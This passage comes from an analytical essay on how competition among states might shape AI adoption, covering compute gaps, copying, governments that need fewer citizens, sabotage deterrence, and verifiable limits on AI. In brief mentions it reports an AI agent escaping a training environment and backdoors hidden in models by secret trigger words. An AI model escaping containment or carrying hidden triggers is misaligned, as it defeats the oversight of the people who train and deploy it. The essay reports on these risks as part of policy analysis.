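| Efficiency in choosing experiments | Doubles every 3 months | 25% |

The size of the leader's advantage depends heavily on which row comes closest to state power. If it is research efficiency, a six-month lead makes the leader four times as efficient. If it is final results, the leader's advantage is about a third, which rivals might offset with a larger army or better allies.

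If the leader and follower both double their computing power every nine months, a constant lag also keeps the ratio of their computing power constant. The follower never catches up, but the proportional gap widens only if the leader grows faster.

### Why a capable model does not make a powerful state

Any government with enough chips can run Kimi K3.1 Pro. Norway and Niger could both download it the same day, but Norway could use it in far more offices, laboratories and warships. Moonshot, the model's developer, ran short of computing capacity with the earlier Kimi K3 and had to stop accepting new subscriptions three days after presenting it in July 2026 (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*).

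Hardware is much more concentrated than knowledge of how to build models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The total stock is growing 3.3-fold a year, so if both countries' shares stay the same, this sevenfold gap puts China about 20 months behind in computing power, compared with about three months in published models. The location of chips is only a rough guide to state power, since private companies own most of those in the United States and rent many of them to customers abroad.

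Turning computing power into military strength takes further time. Suppose a new weapon needs four years of design and software work, then six years of testing, factory building and training. If AI made the design and software work ten times as fast, the project would still take 6.4 years. AI might eventually shorten the other six years too, through better robots or simulated tests, but progress on research benchmarks is weak evidence that this has happened.

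### When copying falls behind

AI could make selection among states faster than it has ever been, even if no state died. When states grow at different rates, the odds in the formula can describe shares of power instead of numbers of states, and s is then roughly the difference in growth rates. States that together hold 10 percent of the world's power and grow by 5 percent a year, while the rest grow by 3 percent, need about 230 years to reach 90 percent. If AI raised their growth to 20 percent and left the others at 3 percent, they would need 29 years, or 12 years if it raised their growth to 50 percent.

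No country has sustained growth of 20 percent for long, so these are not forecasts. But AI agents could relax one of the usual limits on growth, the supply of workers. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the computing power produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's best models. If there were 100 million agents, divided in the same proportions as past computing power, the United States would gain 72 million, equal to about 40 percent of its human workforce, and China would gain 10 million, or a little over 1 percent of its own. One agent is not equivalent to one worker, because agents can work day and night but cannot do physical work such as laying bricks. Still, the difference between the two countries is large enough to affect growth if companies find useful work for all the agents.

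Whether such a gap keeps widening depends on how quickly rivals copy. Let D be the natural logarithm of the ratio between the leader's power and a rival's. Each year new advances increase D by a, and copying closes a fraction c of the gap:

dD/dt = a − cD

The gap stops growing when D equals a/c, at which point the leader is e^(a/c) times as powerful as its rival. With a = 0.02 and c = 0.1, the leader ends up 1.22 times as powerful. If AI made a ten times as large and left copying unchanged, the leader would end up 7.4 times as powerful. But if AI also made copying ten times as fast, the ratio would settle at 1.22 again, only sooner. AI therefore increases the leader's eventual advantage only if it speeds up advances more than it speeds up copying.

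Open-weight models and the falling price of AI make copying faster. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of performance is dropping faster than it did for any earlier transformative technology. But a leading state can slow copying if its companies stop releasing their best models or if it restricts chip sales. Stewart also reports that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. The published three-month lag measures copying under present policies, which a government that felt threatened could change within weeks.

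A large advantage does not always lead to conquest. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, yet it did not destroy the Soviet Union. It had few bombs at first, its public was tired of war, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe in response. Benin had no such means of retaliation in 1897, and Britain conquered it within weeks. This suggests that an AI lead would be most dangerous to states that have neither nuclear weapons nor a protector.

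If AI did set off a short burst of conquest or extreme growth, it would also be hard to tell which of the winner's traits had helped it, as with militarism and coal. For example, if the United States came to dominate because most of the chips were there when the transition began, its elections, gun laws and private health insurance would all become more influential, whether or not they had helped it win.

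## What does the model predict for AI-equipped states?

A lead in AI would be worth little to a state whose AI systems ignored its orders. That danger gets most of the attention in writing about AI risk, but it is separate from the effects of competition among states. To isolate those effects, we can assume that every AI system does what the government running it wants. States then gain or lose because of their own traits, choices, resources and luck.

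Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, said in a February 2025 interview with the career advice group 80,000 Hours that obedient AI would not guarantee a good outcome. Great powers could each have AI that served them faithfully and still fight one another, or risk nuclear war as the United States and the Soviet Union did. No country is yet an AI-equipped state, one where AI does most of the military, economic and administrative work, so any forecast has to rest on older history and a few years of early evidence.

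### Adopt or lose ground

In 2015 Dafoe proposed a theory of "military–economic adaptationism", in which competition leaves societies little long-run choice about technology. He accepts the old saying that technology merely opens a door, but adds that military and economic competition "forces us through". Any society can ignore an invention, but once one society uses it to gain an advantage, the others must eventually adopt it or lose resources to the first.

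In this theory, selection can work even if no state dies. A state that adopts a successful practice grows at its neighbours' expense, and most change happens when other states copy it. A government could refuse for years to let AI design its weapons or manage its supplies, but it would find refusing harder once a rival was visibly gaining from using AI in these ways.

Often no state has to suffer the penalty. Dafoe uses the term "vicarious selection", which comes from the history of aviation. Engineers test model wings in a wind tunnel instead of building planes and seeing which ones crash. Governments similarly hold war games, study other countries' wars and change their plans before they lose a war themselves. This makes the theory compatible with long periods of peace, but also harder to test. Dafoe acknowledges that if a government buys military AI because it fears falling behind, critics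 of the theory can say the real cause is an ideology of national greatness.

Dafoe therefore looked for a society that had resisted competitive pressure. His main case is Japan, which turned away from firearms for about two centuries until Perry's steamships arrived. He concludes that Japan was free to choose only while stronger states left it alone. The case supports him, though it also shows that such freedom can last a long time.

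His British example is weaker. Following the historian Thomas Hughes, Dafoe says Britain kept local electricity systems, which suited its tradition of local government, until the Second World War made them too expensive. But Parliament had ordered a national grid in 1926. Although the First World War had shown how inefficient local supply was, Britain made the change in peacetime, and cheaper electricity would have been reason enough to make it.

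Dafoe concedes that military competition has declined greatly, but argues that fear for national security can still drive reform. His theory therefore relies mainly on economic rivalry and fear when applied to AI. Economic rivalry threatens a state's survival less than war does. A country that adopts AI ten years late may become poorer than its neighbours but keep its independence, and its voters may prefer that to adopting it sooner.

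### Governments that need fewer people

Competition could also change how governments treat their own citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their people partly because they need them to work, pay taxes, staff government offices and serve in the army. A government has reason to build schools if it needs skilled workers, and to extend political rights if it needs willing soldiers. If AI took over most of this work, elections might continue, but governments would have fewer other reasons to care what citizens wanted.

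Taxes give an idea of how large the change could be. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of national output:

R = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

- R is the maximum revenue from labour taxes divided by national output.
- α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, which includes AI systems.
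- ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when taxes rise.

American workers have received about 60 percent of national output for more than a century, so α is about 0.4. If ε is 0.5, a value invented for illustration, labour taxes could raise at most 46 percent of output. If AI pushed α up to 0.9, labour taxes could raise less than 10 percent, and the government would have to get most of its revenue from AI and its owners.

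Irwin and colleagues propose a "token tax", a surcharge on the use of AI models that goes to the country where the customer is. They want governments to pass it before those governments lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The tax could replace lost revenue, but it would not make a government depend on its people again. Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens who live on state support instead of paying for the state may lose much of their political leverage.

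Both groups of researchers compare this future to rentier states, which live largely off income such as oil revenue. Irwin and colleagues write that most people in countries such as Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose rulers have spent much of their oil money on public jobs and subsidies. These two countries are better evidence for a milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues also describe, in which people live comfortably but have little say in government. Norway is a partial counterexample. It was a democracy before it found large oil fields in 1969 and has remained one, but it also kept taxing its citizens and still needed their work.

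Soldiers and police can also refuse orders, which limits what any government can do to the population they come from. In December 1989, the Romanian army changed sides during an uprising, and the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fell within days. A force of perfectly obedient machines would remove that limit. Assuming that AI obeys the state therefore eases concern about the machines but raises concern about how rulers would use them.

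The argument has two steps. First, competition pushes governments to adopt AI. This step requires growth or copying. Second, governments that no longer need their citizens begin to neglect them. This could happen without rivalry among states, even in a world with only one government.

Kulveit and colleagues add that those who resist the pressure to replace people will eventually lose out to those who do not. The strength of this selection depends on how much growth a state gives up by treating its people well. Two AI-equipped states might start at the same size and reinvest nearly everything they produce, except that the second gives its citizens a tenth of what it would have reinvested. If the first grows by 20 percent a year, the second grows by 18 percent. After ten years the first state would be 18 percent larger, an advantage the second could offset with better allies. After fifty years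 the first would be 2.3 times as large. Selection against generous states would thus be weak during a short transition but could become serious if rapid growth and hostile competition lasted for generations.

AI could also weaken a restraint on war. In the earlier example from selectorate theory, a war brought $1,000 in plunder and cost everyone $20. A leader with 100 supporters had good reason to avoid it, because each supporter's share was only $10. If machines did the fighting and the cost fell to $2, each supporter would gain $8. The caution Rendall expects of democratic voters would then be less reliable, even if elections were as free as before.

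### Guarding relative power

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) begin *Superintelligence Strategy* much as neorealists do, with states that protect their relative strength under anarchy. That strength used to depend on wealth and population, but Hendrycks and colleagues think it may come to depend on AI chips, since a chip that runs a capable agent does some of the work of a skilled employee.

Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, because it could speed up the invention of weapons. A state might build a cyberweapon that could shut down a rival's power and water. It would then win most disputes, but the rival could still threaten nuclear retaliation. If the state could also find every enemy submarine and missile launcher, or shoot down every missile, it would have what they call a strategic monopoly, and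 its rivals would survive only if it let them.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to act before this happens. Governments would first spy on a threatening AI project, then secretly corrupt its training, then openly attack its data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. Burying the data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff. If every government knows this, none should attempt a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues call the standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

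This forecast depends more on foresight than on selection. Governments would act because they could imagine losing their independence, before any state had lost it. Like Mearsheimer's theory, the forecast could be right even if states never died. Evidence that governments fail to act in time would count against it. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Attacking the programme looked too dangerous then, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres would be even more dangerous.

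Hacking carries less risk. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges without starting a war, but it only delayed Iran's nuclear programme. Sabotage would also protect some states much better than others. The United States and China could plausibly threaten each other's AI projects, but Niger could threaten neither. If sabotage became common, it would favour states that were good at hiding their projects, which would make other states more suspicious.

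### Models spread, chips do not

Institutions change when governments copy them. Japan's army learned from France and then Germany, but it remained a Japanese army with its own factions. A copy of an AI model, by contrast, is identical to the original, so a defence ministry that downloads one immediately gets all its skills and faults. In Godfrey-Smith's terms, the fidelity of inheritance is nearly perfect. The ministry still has to decide which officers will use the model and whose advice it will overrule, and those arrangements are no easier to copy than before.

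According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a state's power will depend both on how capable its AI systems are and on how many chips it has to run them. Chips, unlike models, cannot be downloaded. If China obtained every American model but the United States kept about seven times as much computing power, the United States could still run about seven copies of each model for every Chinese copy.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) described this pattern early. It forecast that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, while the United States kept its lead in total computing power. The forecast was a little optimistic about Chinese models, which still lagged by three months in December 2026, but the United States has kept its lead in computing power.

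Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, illustrates why the hardware gap is so persistent. Epoch AI compares Huawei and the American company Nvidia by their supply of usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and by how much computing power each gets from a gigabyte of it. Multiplying the two gaps gives the gap in total computing power produced.

| | 2026 | 2028 (projected) |
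|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's lead in usable memory | 73-fold | 11-fold |
| Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte | Nearly 3-fold | 9-fold |
| Combined lead | About 200-fold | About 100-fold |

China should catch up considerably in memory, but Nvidia's chips are improving faster, which cancels most of the benefit. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. These figures compare the two companies' output, not the two countries' total stocks. China also has imported chips and chips from other domestic makers, so its total computing power is much more than a hundredth of America's.

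Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips in November 2026, and projects 141,000 by early 2028. That is growth of about 1.5-fold a year, less than half the recent growth rate of the world's total stock. This is only one site, but its growth doesn't suggest that China is about to close the gap.

China has responded to a shortage of chips by pooling computing capacity across the country through a national network, which its government launched in 2022. According to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, the target was more than 300 exaflops (300 billion billion calculations a second) by 2025, with 60 percent of that capacity in designated hub regions. China made this change deliberately, without having lost a war or a province. Whether it works will depend on how well officials allocate the pooled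 capacity.

### Two contenders and one export licence

If only the United States and China can build the most powerful AI, luck will matter even more than it did among eight great powers. In Moran's model of drift, a trait that starts in one of two units takes over with probability r/(1 + r), where r is again the carrier's relative rate of reproduction. A trait with a 10 percent advantage takes over 52 percent of the time, and even one that doubles the rate of reproduction takes over only two-thirds of the time. If one of the two countries came to dominate, its victory would be weak evidence that its political system was better suited to AI.

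Individual decisions could matter as much as luck. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would receive more AI computing power than its own factories could produce in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. One government's export policy could thus give its main rival the equivalent of two or three years of industrial development. A theory of selection cannot predict whether an American president will allow such exports, and with only two contenders, there are no other cases to average that decision with.

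Among the remaining states, competition would probably work through influence. Most countries have few advanced chips and must rent computing power from the few that have many. Irwin and colleagues note that the countries hosting the chips also have legal authority over them. A host country could therefore cut off a small state's access to its AI, even if that AI obeyed the small state perfectly. This would give the host leverage over the small state's army and tax office without an invasion, so the change would not appear in counts of state deaths.

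By Krasner's argument, this dependence might also discourage conquest, because threatening to withdraw computing power is cheaper than governing a hostile population. Conquest would become more attractive if AI made occupation cheap, for example by replacing the soldiers and police now needed to control a conquered city. We cannot tell from current evidence which effect would be larger.

### Copying a bad practice exactly

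States that learn deliberately can also learn the wrong thing, as Japan's army did when it copied the frontal attack. AI could spread that kind of mistake within weeks. If twenty governments used the same model to judge whether an enemy was about to attack, they might all misread the same signal. Separately trained intelligence services would make more varied mistakes, and some would notice the error.

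A practice can also spread because it helps each state that adopts it, even though it makes all of them less safe. Human review of military decisions may be one of the first safeguards weakened this way. Suppose two rivals each require an officer to approve any attack. In a clash, each has a 50 percent chance of winning, and the risk of accidental war is 1 percent a year. One of them lets its AI attack without approval, reacts faster, and raises its chance of winning to 60 percent. The other soon does the same, so each again has a 50 percent chance, but the risk of accidental war is now 5 percent a year. Over ten years, that is a risk of about 40 percent, compared with about 10 percent when both required approval.

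These numbers are invented, but the worry has a precedent in finance. In the flash crash of May 2010, automated trading programs reacted to one another and American share prices plunged within minutes, though no trader had intended this. Dafoe notes that emergency rules stopped the trading and allowed some of the trades to be reversed. An exchange can impose such rules because it has authority over the traders. Under anarchy, no one has such authority over two armies, and a missile strike can't be reversed.

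Selection might eventually remove states that automated recklessly, but a country that restrained its AI could also be a victim of an accidental war between two that did not. If the war involved nuclear weapons, there might be no later competition in which the survivors could use what they had learned.

### Limits that rivals can check

States could avoid some of these outcomes by agreeing to limit AI, much as they have tried to limit conquest. The most detailed recent proposals for limits come from companies. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that AI developers should compare their progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) included OpenAI's own scores, although publishing them gave competitors a clearer view of the company's position.

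Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and said it did so "at a real competitive cost".

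Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in return and offered to collaborate, but doubted that perplexity would work well as a limit. Perplexity reflects only the first stage of training. Models learn much of their skill at coding and science in a later stage, reinforcement learning, and a cap on perplexity would encourage companies to put more effort into that stage. Companies could also game the measure.

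Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how fast progress would continue under such a cap. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, general ability improved 52 percent as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall (95 percent confidence interval: 35 to 75 percent). At best, a cap would therefore roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, particularly if their developers had no other way to improve them.

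OpenAI and Anthropic compete fiercely, yet they exchanged sensitive measurements within two weeks. This is modest evidence that rivals can begin to change the terms on which they compete. But neither company can bind the Chinese government, Moonshot or the American military. If every American developer stopped for three months while Chinese developers continued, the present gap between American and Chinese published models could close.

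The companies also want limits mainly because people may lose the ability to understand and control AI. If AI reliably obeyed, as we are assuming, that reason would largely disappear. Governments would then agree to limits only if they feared one another's AI more than they valued their own. Hendrycks and colleagues are pessimistic about voluntary pauses for a similar reason. Armies want the abilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking. They call a treaty without verification toothless, because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

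How much verification a treaty needs depends on how much a state could gain by cheating. By the same calculation used earlier for conquest, if a state gains 10 from undetected cheating and loses 20 when caught, cheating has a negative expected return once inspectors catch more than a third of violations. If AI raises the gain to 100 and the loss stays the same, they need to catch more than 83 percent. An inspection system good enough for an ordinary arms treaty might fail for a treaty on superintelligence, even if it caught the same share of violations.

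A treaty is harder to enforce when secret projects can be finished quickly. If inspectors have a 20 percent chance of discovering a secret project in any given month, they will find 93 percent of projects that take a year but only 49 percent of those that take three months. A treaty would be much easier to enforce if it covered something slow and visible, such as building large data centres.

There is some evidence that researchers can roughly estimate a site's capacity without access to the building. Epoch AI estimated the Huawei site's capacity from satellite images, a model that infers power from cooling equipment, company statements, and information about which chips were available. But satellite images can't show whether the chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a model that an agreement prohibits.

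Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could settle this. An AI system would examine the code inside a data centre and report only whether the site was complying, so neither side would have to reveal its secrets to human inspectors. They call the idea speculative. The assumption that AI is obedient raises another problem, because an inspector that faithfully serves one state cannot reassure the other, so both governments would need to trust its design. Dafoe agrees with Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, that a developer can hide a backdoor in a model, so that a few secret words completely change its behaviour, and that current methods can hardly detect one.

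AI might still help governments reach agreements. Negotiators often conceal how much they would concede, because the other side would use the information against them. As a result, both sides may miss a deal they would have preferred to fighting. Dafoe imagines two AI delegates that bargain in a sealed environment and can release only an agreed proposal or a message that there is none. They could share their governments' real limits without those limits leaking. Dafoe does not assume that AI will become good at cooperation just by becoming more capable. Two AI systems with unfamiliar goals and no shared history might find it harder to understand each other than two human diplomats do.

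### Predictions that could fail

The table lists what competition among AI-equipped states should produce under particular conditions. To test a prediction, researchers would first have to check whether its condition held, using evidence other than the outcome. Otherwise a theorist could explain away any failed prediction by saying that competition must have been too weak.

| If | Then expect | What would count against it |
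|---|---|---|
| Military rivals can all obtain similar models and enough chips | Their armies adopt similar uses of AI within years, mostly by copying | They use AI in very different ways for a decade, and those that refuse useful systems lose no ground |
| Models spread freely but a few states keep most of the chips | Those states gain economic and political influence, while few states die | Chip-poor states keep their share of world output and remain as free to defy chip-rich ones |
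| Governments need far fewer workers, taxpayers and soldiers | They respond less to their citizens, first where courts and elections were already weak | Responsiveness holds up long after labour's share of income and the number of soldiers have fallen sharply |
| Rivalry among states is what drives this neglect | It goes furthest in states that face strong rivals | Secure states neglect their citizens just as much |
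| A state openly approaches a decisive lead in AI | Rivals able to sabotage its projects do so, or extract limits by threatening to | Rivals see the lead coming, have the means to act, and let it happen |
| Inspectors can detect violations before they pay off | Great powers can keep limits on AI for many years | Governments abandon well-inspected limits as readily as uninspected ones |
| AI makes conquest and occupation cheap, and other states stop reversing conquests | State deaths rise, first among states without nuclear weapons or a protector | Conquest stays rare for decades although weak states are easy to take |
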